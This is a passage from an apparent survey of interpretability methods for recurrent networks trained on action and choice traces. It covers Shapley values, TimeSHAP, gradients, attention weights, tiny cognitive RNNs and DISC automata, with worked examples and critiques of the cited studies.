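A perturbation test changes part of a trace, runs the network again and records how the output changes. It explains one decision at a time, so it can be useful even when an extracted automaton would be too large to read. The hard part is deciding what counts as removing an action from a trace. Researchers also use gradients and attention weights, which take less computation and don't require changing the trace, but are easier to misread.

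### Sharing the credit between a key and a door

Deleting one action at a time can miss the effect of redundant actions. Suppose an agent picks up the key twice and then opens the door (k, k, d), and the classifier labels it "careful". Deleting either k leaves the other in place, so the label doesn't change, and deleting d doesn't change it either. Every action therefore gets a score of zero, even though opening the door would count against the agent if both k's were deleted.

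The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players, avoids this by looking at every combination of actions. Start with an empty trace and put the actions back one at a time in a random order, each in its original position. Record how much the output changes when action i goes back in. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

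φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of actions, the sum runs over every set S of actions other than i, and v(S) is the output for the trace containing only the actions in S. The fraction is the share of orders for restoring the actions in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the key and the door, let v be 1 for "careful" and 0 for "careless".

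| Actions kept | From k, d | From d, k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Key only | 1 | 1 |
| Door only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

In the sequence k, d, restoring the key before the door leaves the output at 1 throughout. Restoring the door first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and restoring the key then raises it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the key's contribution is +1/2 and the door's is −1/2. In d, k, restoring the key never changes the output, so its average is 0, while restoring the door always lowers the output by 1, so its average is −1. In k, k, d, where deleting any single action left the output unchanged, the door's average is −1/3 and each key's is +1/6.

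The values always add up to the output for the whole trace minus the output for the empty trace. For the trace k, d, the sum is 0 because an agent that does nothing also counts as careful.

The values depend on the order of the actions, but they aren't enough to identify the rule. A classifier with the rule "the trace doesn't start with a door" or "every door comes straight after a key" would produce the same values on both traces. The traces s, d and k, s, d would separate these rules from "not d until k", but a researcher has to think of testing them.

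Shapley values can, however, expose a shortcut. For the earlier network that calls an agent careful whenever its trace begins with a step, the Shapley values on s, k, d are +1 for the step and 0 for the other two actions. For a network that follows the real rule, they are 0 for the step, +1/2 for the key and −1/2 for the door. Fidelity on the recorded traces couldn't distinguish the two networks, but the Shapley calculation does, because it tests traces that aren't in the recordings, such as k, d without the step.

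### How TimeSHAP perturbs a sequence

The number of combinations doubles with each extra action, so exact Shapley values are practical only for short traces. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapted KernelSHAP, an existing approximation, to recurrent networks. KernelSHAP switches off random subsets of the inputs, runs the network each time, and fits a linear model to the outputs with one coefficient per input. It weights the subsets so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of subsets grows.

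Applied naively to a recurrent network, KernelSHAP would keep the hidden state fixed and perturb only the latest event. The latest event would then get all the credit, whatever the network remembered from earlier. TimeSHAP perturbs the whole sequence, which it treats as a grid with one column per event and one row per feature, such as the amount of a payment. It can switch off three kinds of thing:

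- an event, by replacing every value in its column with the average from the training data
- a feature, by replacing its values in all events at once
- a single cell, such as the amount of the latest payment.

Long histories still contain too many events. TimeSHAP therefore splits the sequence into an older part and a recent part and computes the exact Shapley value of each, which takes only four combinations. The recent part starts as just the latest event, and TimeSHAP moves the split backwards until the older part's value is close to zero. It then treats all the older events as one.

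It keeps separate only the cells that pair an important event with an important feature, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, this reduces 600 cells to 13 groups, which have 8,192 possible combinations.

Grouping the past works well if old events really have no effect, but it can hide effects that cancel. In the trace k, d, s, s, s, the key is worth +1/2 and the door −1/2, so together they are worth 0. The procedure would merge them into a past that seems to have no effect. In k, s, s, d, the older part keeps a value of +1/2 wherever the split falls, so the procedure keeps the key separate.

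### A bank's fraud detector

Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP on a network that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gains access to someone's bank account. The network has a layer of gated recurrent units and was trained on about 20 million real events. Roughly 70 per cent were logins, 20 per cent were transactions, and 10 per cent were "enrolments", such as a new password or a new device. On test data, the network detected 79.9 per cent of fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89 per cent of legitimate cases.

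The median history had about 139 events, which gives about 7 × 10^41 combinations. Grouping older events together cut the median to 14. The share of histories short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58.3 per cent. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the attributions fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their average. The attributions are still very noisy, although many are close to zero, which inflates the ratio.

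In the cases the network flagged, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score on average and the earlier events for 59 per cent. Most of that 59 per cent came from the four events just before the latest one. The effect of events further back averaged about zero, but in a fair number of cases an event between 5 and 20 places back had a large effect.

The network gave one history of 286 events a fraud score of 0.84. The attributions for the last five events were as follows.

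| Event | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.48 |
| Login | 0.049 |
| Transaction | 0.089 |
| Transaction | 0.24 |
| Transaction that the network was scoring | 0.001 |

Bento and colleagues conclude that the network detects an enrolment followed by a login and a transaction, which is a typical pattern in stolen accounts. The attributions fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because TimeSHAP never changed the order of the events. A network that raised its fraud score after any recent enrolment might produce similar attributions. Moving the enrolment to after the transactions would test this directly.

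Redundant events share the credit, as the two keys did, so a value as low as the 0.001 in the last row suggests that this transaction added little suspicion even when the earlier events were switched off.

The most useful finding was that the client's age had an average attribution of 0.090, about the same as the type of event. This led Bento and colleagues to suspect that the network treated age groups differently, and a later audit found a disparity in false positives for older clients. The attribution led to a prediction about the network's errors that the researchers could check, which is better evidence than agreement with what fraud analysts already believed. An attribution alone can't show that a network is unfair, though, since older people may be more frequent targets of fraud.

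TimeSHAP gave two features zero attribution everywhere, and each feature turned out to have the same value in every event. This result is only a weak check on the method. TimeSHAP replaces a feature with its average, which changes nothing when the feature is constant, so it would have given these two zero however heavily the network relied on them.

### What it means to remove an action

Averages are a reasonable replacement for amounts of money but not for the names of actions. In a one-hot encoding, the average event in the fraud data would be roughly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an impossible action that is 70 per cent login, 20 per cent transaction and 10 per cent enrolment.

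Deleting the action avoids mixtures but can leave a trace that no agent could produce. If an agent picks up C and stacks it on B, deleting the first action leaves an agent that stacks a block it isn't holding. A training set of complete plans contains no such traces, so the network's output for one may be mostly arbitrary. The attribution then partly measures how the network responds to impossible behaviour. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) makes a related point about KernelSHAP, which assumes that inputs are independent, although in sequences they seldom are.

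One response to this problem is to use a network trained on incomplete traces. Chiari and colleagues trained GRNet on random selections of between 30 and 70 per cent of each plan's actions, so its training data already included traces with missing actions. But the Shapley calculation also needs traces outside that range. If a trace contains half of a plan, any subset with fewer than three fifths of the trace's actions contains less than 30 per cent of the plan. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so about three fifths of the weight goes to comparisons that start from a smaller share of the plan than GRNet saw in training.

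Training with gaps also changes what the test measures. A network like GRNet treats a missing action as one the observer may not have seen, but a researcher may want to know what would have happened if the agent hadn't taken that action. The answers can differ. For example, if observers often miss the key, a well-trained network shouldn't be certain that an agent with the trace "d" is careless.

Another option is to fill the gap with realistic actions, chosen according to how often they occur alongside the rest of the trace. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between this and plain replacement as one between being "true to the data" and "true to the model". Realistic replacements keep the inputs similar to the traces the network was trained on, but they can give credit to actions that the network ignores. In the data where only careful agents start with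 a step, a network that follows the real rule ignores steps. But keeping the step makes the replacements likely to include a key before the door, so the step gets positive credit.

A planning model could also restrict the test to changes that leave a possible plan. In the example with C and B, it would allow deleting the pick-up and the stacking together but not the pick-up alone. The drawback is that the two actions would then share one score.

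The simplest way to guarantee that every trace is possible is to use only prefixes, because an agent could always perform the first few actions of a real plan. The researcher records how the output changes after each action. This works well on d, k, where the output falls by 1 at the door and then does not change. On k, d the output is 1 throughout, so both actions get zero, and the test does not show that the key made the door acceptable.

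Unfamiliar traces can be useful, though. Only traces absent from the training data exposed the network that relied on the opening step. A sensible compromise is to allow traces that are unusual but possible and exclude those that no agent could produce.

### Shapley values over time since TimeSHAP

Some recurrent classifiers produce an output after every event instead of once at the end. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to one of these, a network that uses intensive care records to estimate at each time step whether a patient has acquired an infection that resists several drugs. Hospital records have many missing values, which the researchers mark with a mask so that the network processes only the values that exist, and the network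 has therefore already been trained on incomplete inputs.

TempShap, from 2026, gives a separate Shapley value to every input at every time step. Zhao and colleagues tested it on programs, including an LSTM, that forecast temperatures and exchange rates. With 14 weather measurements over 24 hours, there are 336 cells, each holding one measurement at one hour. These can be combined in 2^336 ways, too many to test, so the method uses random orders. It starts with every cell at its average, restores the actual values one by one, and records how much each changes the forecast. It then does the same in reverse order and averages the two results. Each order takes 337 runs of the network, so one explanation with the usual 32 pairs of orders takes 21,568 runs.

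A pair of opposite orders gives the exact answer if inputs interact only two at a time. They do in k, d, where the pair covers every possible order, but not in k, k, d, where the door's effect depends on both keys. In k, k, d, one pair gives all the positive credit to a single key if the door goes back first or last, and gives every action zero if the door goes back between the keys.

TempShap also differs from TimeSHAP in using the negative squared error of the forecast as v, so a positive value means that an input made the forecast more accurate. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the network made the forecast. In a classifier, the difference would matter most when the network is wrong. If a network wrongly calls an agent careful because of its opening step, that step gets a positive value when v is the output for "careful" and a negative value when v measures accuracy.

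To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked cells with averages, a tenth of the grid at a time, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. Shapley rankings did better than scores from changing one input at a time, especially when several inputs carried the same information. The test favours methods that also replace inputs with averages, and the researchers limit their claim accordingly. They found that more realistic replacements gave much the same results, which is reassuring for temperatures, because they vary smoothly, but is weak evidence about action names.

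### Gradients and the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues

A gradient measures how much a tiny change in an input would change the output. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, instead of thousands of runs. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives three common versions. In these, x(t) is the input at step t, f is the output and x̄(t) is a baseline such as zero or the average input.

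| Method | Importance of x(t) |
|---|---|
| Saliency | size of ∂f/∂x(t) |
| Gradient times input | x(t) × ∂f/∂x(t) |
| Integrated gradients | (x(t) − x̄(t)) × average of ∂f/∂x(t) on the way from x̄ to x |

An agent either picks up a key or doesn't, so a tiny change to an action doesn't correspond to a real event. A more serious problem is that the gradient can be close to zero for an action that matters a great deal. In the hand-built careful-agent network, the input gate of the key cell is σ(−6 + 12x), where x is 1 if the agent picks up the key and 0 if not. Going from 0 to 1 opens the gate from 0.0025 to 0.9975. But at x = 1 the gate is almost fully open, so its slope is only about 0.03. Saliency and gradient times input would therefore both be about 0.03 for an action that changed the gate by 0.995.

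Integrated gradients average the slope from 0 to 1. The slope reaches 3 at the halfway point, and the average is exactly 0.995. This fixes the problem, although the calculation depends on how the network responds to half a key.

Ismail and colleagues tested such methods on sequences in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers on artificial data, so they knew which inputs carried a signal. For each method they measured precision (whether the inputs it marked as important contained a signal) and recall (how many of the inputs with a signal it found). In general, the methods did not reliably identify the important inputs.

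The researchers attribute this mainly to the methods confusing when something important happened with which feature was important at that time. They instead score each time step first and then each feature within it, which improved the results substantially.

The benchmark probably overstates the problem for traces that consist only of action names, since each step then has only one feature to find. It seems more relevant to records like the bank's, where every event has dozens of features. Low recall also doesn't necessarily mean that a method explains the network badly. If several inputs carry the same signal, the network may learn to use only one of them, and a method that marks only that one describes the network correctly.

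### Attention weights as explanations

An attention layer like GRNet's averages the hidden states with weights that add up to 1, so the weights can look like each action's share in the decision. In 2019, researchers had a well-known dispute about whether this interpretation is justified.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested recurrent networks with attention that classified texts and answered questions about them. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often hardly affected the output. For many texts, they could also construct weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but led to almost the same output.

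The hand-built network shows how this can happen. Suppose it had an attention layer and received d, k. The broken-rule cell reaches about 0.76 after the door and keeps that value after the key, as it was designed to. Any weighted average of the two values is also about 0.76, so the probability of "careful" is 0.03 whatever the weights are. If all the attention fell on the key, a chart of the weights would highlight an action with a Shapley value of zero.

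Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, so there might be no trained network that would produce them. They proposed four tests:

1. Fix all the weights to be equal and train the network again. On some datasets it did about as well as before, so attention was doing little there and couldn't explain much.
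2. Train the network from several random starting points, to find out how much the weights vary by chance.
3. Give the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They helped it more than equal weights did, so the weights do contain information about which words matter.
4. Train a whole network to make the same predictions with different weights. This was possible to some extent, but these weights were less helpful to the simpler network than the original ones.

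Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the existence of other weights doesn't refute the original ones, because a decision can have more than one valid explanation. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of the decision, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know which actions changed the output, because different weights would give different answers. The third test shows that the weights are informative on average over a dataset, but they can still be wrong about a particular trace. For single decisions, perturbing the trace is more direct, and the weights are best used as a hint about which actions to perturb first.

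### GRNet's unexamined weights

In their preprint, Chiari and colleagues left the analysis of GRNet's attention weights to later work. The published version no longer lists this analysis as future work, and it describes the weights as "representing the contribution of each element of the sequence", which is the claim in dispute. Chiari's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition*, gives the equations for the weights, but its chapter on GRNet reports only accuracy and speed, and its conclusions don't return to the question.

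These weights call for caution because GRNet applies them to the LSTM's hidden states, and the hidden state after an action also reflects everything before it. A large weight on "pick up F" could mean that picking up F mattered, or that the hidden state still contained information about the agent stacking C on B.

Deleting actions from a trace and rerunning GRNet would show which ones changed its decision. Running it on all 1,024 subsets of a ten-action trace would take about a minute. A 20-action trace would take more than 17 hours, so a researcher would have to test a sample of the subsets. Retraining GRNet with equal attention weights would show whether it needs its attention layer. Serina and colleagues built CLERNet without an attention layer and got slightly better average results in online recognition, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to replace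 the retraining test.

CLERNet does offer a different kind of partial explanation. It adds up scores after each action, so Serina and colleagues can plot how much each action adds to each candidate goal's total. In their example with blocks A to D, the first three actions barely change either total, and the correct goal's total rises above the other only when the agent stacks B on A.

This plot accurately shows when the totals changed, but like the prefix test, it can miss the contribution of earlier actions. The agent had to pick up B before stacking it, and the LSTM's score for the stacking may have depended on that earlier action. The plot assigns nearly all the credit to the stacking, just as the prefix test assigned none to the key in k, d. Deleting "pick up B" and running CLERNet again would not reliably show whether the earlier action mattered, because CLERNet was trained on plans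 without gaps, in which agents never stack a block they didn't pick up.

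## Case studies of networks trained on human and animal behaviour

Psychologists and neuroscientists also train recurrent networks on recorded choices, but they usually want to explain the person or animal and not the network.

Most of these networks predict the next choice rather than a goal or a type of agent. They output a probability for each possible action, so each network is a policy that researchers can compare with other theories of how the human or animal decides.

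### Herding virtual cows

Auletta, Kallen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and understanding human action decisions during skillful joint-action*, studied a game in which two players herd four virtual cows into the centre of a large touch screen. The cows move away from a nearby herder and otherwise wander at random. Players herd one cow at a time, so they must repeatedly choose which to herd next.

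The recordings came from an earlier experiment, in which ten pairs of novices supplied 40 successful games and three experienced pairs, including several of the experiment's authors, supplied 48. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study watched replays and marked which cow, if any, each player was herding at each moment.

An LSTM received one second of play as 25 snapshots. Each snapshot had 48 numbers, such as the distances between herders and cows and the speed and direction of each. The network then predicted which cow the player would be herding 640 or 1,280 milliseconds later, with "none" as a fifth possible answer. Novices took 556 milliseconds on average to move from one cow to the next and experts took 470, so in most cases the player hadn't yet set off when the network made its prediction. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

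| Trained on | Tested on | 640 ms ahead | 1,280 ms ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Novices | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Experts | Experts | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Novices | Experts | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Experts | Novices | 40.7 | 37.7 |

A network could do well on the raw recordings by always predicting that players will stay with their current cow. Auletta and colleagues therefore balanced the data so that players switched cows in half the examples, and accuracy stayed above 92 per cent for switches too.

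The scores of around 95 per cent are probably still too high. According to their 2022 preprint, Auletta and colleagues pooled all the games at each skill level and drew the training and test examples from it at random. Two examples that start 40 milliseconds apart share 24 of their 25 snapshots and usually have the same correct answer, so the network may have trained on near copies of many test examples. Accuracy also stayed above 95 per cent for predictions up to 2.56 seconds ahead. This is surprising because the cows wander randomly, but less so if the network had already trained on other moments from the same game.

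This also affects the comparison between experts and novices. The researchers describe the scores in the bottom two rows as near or below chance and conclude that each network is specific to one level of expertise. But random guessing among five answers would be right 20 per cent of the time. The bottom two rows are also the only tests on games that contributed nothing to training, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar games rather than a difference in skill. Testing the novice network on novice pairs left out of its training would show how much.

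### What the rankings say about the players

Auletta and colleagues next used SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, to rank the 48 inputs by their average effect on the predictions. The player's distance from the cows ranked near the top for both groups. For experts, the cows' distance from the player's partner always ranked first, while for novices the cows' distance from the player ranked first more often. They conclude that experts attend more to which cows their partner is better placed to herd.

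That is plausible, but the rankings are weak evidence for it because the inputs overlap. The distance between a cow and the partner, for example, can be calculated from their positions relative to the player. Two networks could therefore use the same rule but rank the inputs differently. The rankings for experts and novices were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.09 at the two time horizons, but two networks trained on the same players might also produce quite different rankings.

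The result for the cows' direction of movement is unclear. Auletta and colleagues report that it mattered more for experts than for novices, but in the published version it ranks in the top 10 for novices and only in the top 20 for experts. In the preprint, it ranked in the top 10 for experts.

For novices, the player's own speed and acceleration often ranked in the top 15, especially when the network predicted "none". Auletta and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to recognise when a player was moving between cows, which took novices longer. The ranking probably reflects how the network recognised these movements rather than novices consulting their own speed when they choose a cow.

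To treat the rankings as facts about the players, one has to make two assumptions, which the researchers say future work needs to validate:

- The 48 inputs include the information that players actually use.
- The network's mapping from inputs to predictions has the same structure as the players' mapping from information to decisions.

Players might also respond to something the inputs leave out, such as where their partner is looking. Hiding the partner's herder for a few seconds could test the conclusion about experts directly. If experts rely on that herder more than novices do, hiding it should worsen their choices more.

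A simple rule may also predict much of this behaviour without a network. In a version of the game played from the herder's viewpoint, *Modelling human navigation and decision dynamics in a first-person herding task* reports that one rule for choosing targets predicted players' choices at every level of practice. This rule closely resembles the one most players seem to follow on the touch screen.

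### Reading strategies from weights

In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) looked for strategies in the networks' weights. They trained small LSTMs on two laboratory games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the Iowa Gambling Task, one person draws cards from four decks, two of which lose money on average. For each game, they compared networks trained on the best-scoring quarter of players with networks trained on the worst-scoring quarter.

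The weights were more widely spread for the best players in the gambling task, but there was no clear difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The abstract reports the pattern without limiting it to the gambling task. Lin and colleagues speculate that better players may use more alternative strategies.

The difference in weights could also arise because people who do well at the gambling task tend to settle on the two good decks. This makes their choices easier to predict, and a network needs larger weights to make confident predictions. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the test pooled the weights of 100 networks trained on the same players. It therefore shows that these networks differ reliably, but doesn't establish that good and bad players think differently.

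### Networks small enough to draw

Another approach is to make the network so small that a researcher can plot everything it does. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks, often with only one to four gated recurrent units, to the choices of individual animals and people. In one task, a monkey chooses between options A and B. One pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these probabilities swap without warning. After each trial, the network receives the monkey's choice and its outcome, and predicts the next choice.

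With one unit, the network's memory is a single number, which Ji-An and colleagues express as the log odds of choosing A:

L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

L is 0 when the two options are equally likely, 2 when the probability of A is 88 per cent, and −2 when it is 12 per cent. The researchers plot the change in L after each trial against its value before the trial. A trial can have only four results (A or B, rewarded or unrewarded), so the plot has four curves, which together describe the network completely.

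Suppose a reward for A always moves L halfway to 3. The change is then 1.5 when L is 0, 0.5 when L is 2, and 0 when L is 3. On the plot this is a straight line that crosses zero at 3, the value the preference would approach with repeated rewards for A. The steepness of the line is the learning rate. If the line is curved, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is.

Researchers can draw the same plot for standard theories. In simple reinforcement learning, the animal keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. In Bayesian inference, it works out the probability that A is currently the better option.

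| Event | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian inference | Network fitted to a monkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice goes unrewarded | Preference moves towards indifference | Same effect as a reward for the other option | Preference moves towards indifference |
| The less preferred option pays | Large change | Small change | Large change |

This monkey's network resembles reinforcement learning on both counts. Its lines are also curved, which none of the standard models had predicted.

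With two units, the plot becomes a map with arrows showing where the memory moves next from each point. One of these maps revealed an unexpected kind of forgetting. When an option gave no reward, its value drifted towards that of the other option instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a good use of such a network because it produces a simple rule that other researchers can test without the network.

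The method also works on artificial agents. Earlier researchers had concluded that a network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task planned ahead using a model of the task. But the network's plot looked much more like that of Bayesian inference.

### How well tiny networks predict

Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 cognitive models on the animal tasks and more than ten on the human ones. A network with a given number of units predicted choices better than every cognitive model with the same number of changing variables, although some of the improvements were modest. A network with one or two units has little memory, but it has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with between 2 and 10 for the cognitive models. The researchers scored every model on trials left out of training, so the networks can't have predicted better merely by memorising choices.

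A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one subject before it did better than the cognitive models, but the human data had only 150 to 200 trials per person. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a tiny network for each person to reproduce the large network's probabilities. The tiny network is a surrogate for the large one, so it may attribute to one person a habit that the large network learned from others.

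The human results are also harder to plot, because the networks that best predicted people's choices had 5 to 20 units, and each unit adds a dimension. Ji-An and colleagues instead fitted linear equations, which are readable but approximate, to the changes in preference.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, also found that a tiny network scored lower than a larger one. They fitted several networks to the choices 1,392 people made between two slot machines, and scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than a minimal model. A standard cognitive model scored 0.22, a tiny recurrent network 0.31 and an LSTM 0.38. But they fitted one tiny network to everybody, with each person's identity as an input, which is a harder test than fitting one per person.

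### Charging the network for what it remembers

Instead of limiting the number of units, a researcher can make the network pay for using them. In 2023, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, described a network with five memory variables. A separate small network updates each variable, and noise limits how much information gets through. If a variable has the value z, the network passes on m × z plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and pays a cost of

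½ (m²z² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Training adjusts both m and σ. If m is 0 and σ is 1, only noise gets through and the penalty is zero. If m is 1 and σ is 0.1, a value of 1 gets through almost unchanged and the penalty is about 2.3 each time. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the total penalty, so the network keeps a variable only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The inputs to each update carry a similar penalty, which encourages simple update rules. Each variable can still take any value, unlike the memory of state-regularised networks, which is restricted to a few fixed states.

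Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents with known policies. One agent kept a running value for each of its two options, left and right. The trained network used two of its five variables. Each closely followed one of the agent's values and changed only after the matching choice. The method also recovered a different agent, in which one variable tracked recent rewards and affected how the other changed. These tests are encouraging, but both agents had only two variables, and the researchers generated 500,000 trials for each.

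They then fitted the network to 20 rats choosing between two options whose payouts drifted. With β at 0.003 it predicted about as well as the best model that researchers had built by hand, and with β at 0.001 it did slightly better and matched an LSTM. For one rat, they show how the strategy depends on β:

| β | Variables in use | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes seeking rewards with repeating past choices |
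| 0.01 | 2 | One mainly seeks rewards; a slower one repeats past choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | As above, plus a very slow one that changes how the other two update |

The rat's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so the number of variables partly reflects how much accuracy the researcher will give up for simplicity. The hand-built model also has three variables, including a very slow one, but its slow variable affects the choice directly and does not affect how the other variables update. Two readable models can therefore predict about equally well but describe different mechanisms.

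### Extensions and successors

Researchers have since applied disentangled networks to more complicated behaviour. Liu (2024) used one to study rhesus monkeys in a competitive game, where a standard learning model explained only part of their behaviour. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a network fitted to 41 people who learned an abstract task in a brain scanner, and reports that a few of its variables matched the task's hidden structure. However, the network was first trained on simulated data from a hand-built model and then adjusted to the participants, so some of the match may come from that model.

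A different compromise is to keep the policy readable and use a network only to model how it changes. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) models each choice a mouse makes with a simple weighted formula and uses a network to infer how the weights change. It found that rewards could affect learning for several trials afterwards.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, replaced the network with a computer program. A language model repeatedly edited programs, and the system kept those that predicted choices well. On five sets of human and animal data, the best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks on average, but they were too long and repetitive to read easily. The system then shortened them, which made them somewhat less accurate. Nearly all of the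 programs still predicted better than the hand-built models, and the simplest were also easier to understand than those models by one measure of programming effort.

One program gave an unexpected account of how people choose among four options. It replaces the value of the chosen option with the latest reward, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. If people do this, a high reward on the last trial should make them repeat their choice, but high rewards before that should make them switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the choices. The program came from the same data, so a new experiment would be a stronger test, but they had not designed the program to show the pattern.

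### Why prediction doesn't settle the mechanism

The best of these studies give an account of behaviour that is readable and predicts choices left out of training. They can't establish that the person or animal makes choices the way the network does. Miller and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their method and say that such systems generate hypotheses but don't test them.

Different methods can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two automated methods on a planning task. One method's model kept a mixture of planning and habit, and added a bias against repeating a choice that had just gone unrewarded. The other method's model dropped the explicit mixture and had no such bias. The methods agreed better on a learning task, where both models included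 some form of forgetting. Agreement between methods makes a mechanism more credible, although both could share the same mistake.

Brain recordings provide evidence that is not available from choices alone. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make, and the networks' internal activity then matched features already reported in recordings from macaques. Jain (2025) fitted a disentangled network to mice's choices and dopamine signals together and found that the same variables could account for both. This is weaker evidence than predicting the dopamine signals from the choices alone would have been.

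Some choices may also follow no rule. In the slot-machine task, Luo and colleagues compared people who had one free choice left with people who had six, and so had more reason to explore. Networks with information about each person's identity predicted 82 per cent of choices in the first case and 76 per cent in the second. The standard cognitive model had about the same six-point gap, so the more flexible networks had not found a pattern in the extra variability. A better model might still find one, but the result suggests that people do choose more randomly when they have time to explore, and that the most accurate explanation of such choices would include some randomness.

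## Direct comparisons of LSTMs with automata learned from the same traces

A researcher can learn an automaton from the labelled traces and use it as the classifier, instead of explaining a recurrent network. The main test of how much accuracy this loses comes from Shvo and colleagues, whose automata for office agents, Crystal Island players and malware were used as examples earlier. Their method, Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Sequence Classification (DISC), was about as accurate as an LSTM on three of six datasets and 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the other three.

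### How DISC learns an automaton

DISC learns one automaton for each class to tell that class apart from all the others. Suppose the class is "careful" and there are four training traces. The agent is careful in (k, d) and (s, k), and careless in (d, k) and (s, d).

The program first arranges the traces in a prefix tree, as in state merging. Here the tree has eight nodes: the empty trace, k, s, d, k-d, s-k, s-d and d-k. Each node records how many careful and careless traces pass through it. A trace counts for 1 divided by its length, so that long traces don't outweigh short ones. The four traces here each count for a half.

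The program then uses integer programming to assign each node to one of a limited number of states. A solver searches for whole numbers that minimize a chosen quantity while satisfying a list of constraints. For each node and each state, one variable is 1 if the node belongs to that state and 0 if it doesn't. The most important constraint is that if two nodes share a state, the same action must take both to the same next state, because otherwise the automaton wouldn't be deterministic.

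The cost has three parts:

- the error at every node, which is the weight of the careless traces there if the node's state accepts, and of the careful traces if it rejects
- a penalty for each entry in the transition table that leads to a different state
- a very small penalty for each node outside an absorbing state, which is a state the automaton never leaves. ("Has key" and "rule broken" are both absorbing.)

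For the four traces, the errors and table entries are as follows.

| Automaton | Error | Entries that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| One state, accepts everything | 3.0 | 0 |
| Two states, rejects any trace with a door | 2.0 | 1 |
| Three states, "no door before the first key" | 1.5 | 2 |

With a penalty of 0.3 per entry, the totals are 3.0, 2.3 and 2.1, so the solver picks the three-state automaton. With a penalty of 0.7, they are 3.0, 2.7 and 2.9, so the solver picks the two-state automaton, in which the key has no effect. The penalty can therefore change what the automaton appears to show about the agent. Shvo and colleagues tried 11 penalty values and, for most datasets, kept the one that worked best on traces they had set aside.

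No automaton can get the error below 1.5 here, because careful and careless traces can both begin with s, and every trace starts from the empty prefix. Counting errors at every node pushes the solver towards automata that identify a trace's class as early as possible.

### Combining the votes

Several automata may accept the same trace, or none may. DISC turns their votes into probabilities with Bayes' rule:

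p(class c given the votes) ∝ p(c) × p(vote of c's automaton if the class is c) / p(the same vote if it isn't)

It estimates these quantities from held-out traces. Suppose there are three equally common classes.

| Class | Accepts its own traces | Accepts other traces | Factor if it accepts | Factor if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Careless | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
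| Lost | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |

If the "careful" and "lost" automata accept a trace and the "careless" one rejects it, the weights are 9, 3 and 0.25, and "careful" gets a probability of 73 per cent. If all three reject it, "lost" gets the highest probability, 58 per cent, because its automaton is the least reliable and its rejection therefore counts least. The diagram for "lost" can't then explain the answer, since that automaton rejected the trace.

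The rule also assumes that the automata make errors independently. This is doubtful for automata learned from the same traces, so the probabilities are approximate.

### Accuracy on six datasets

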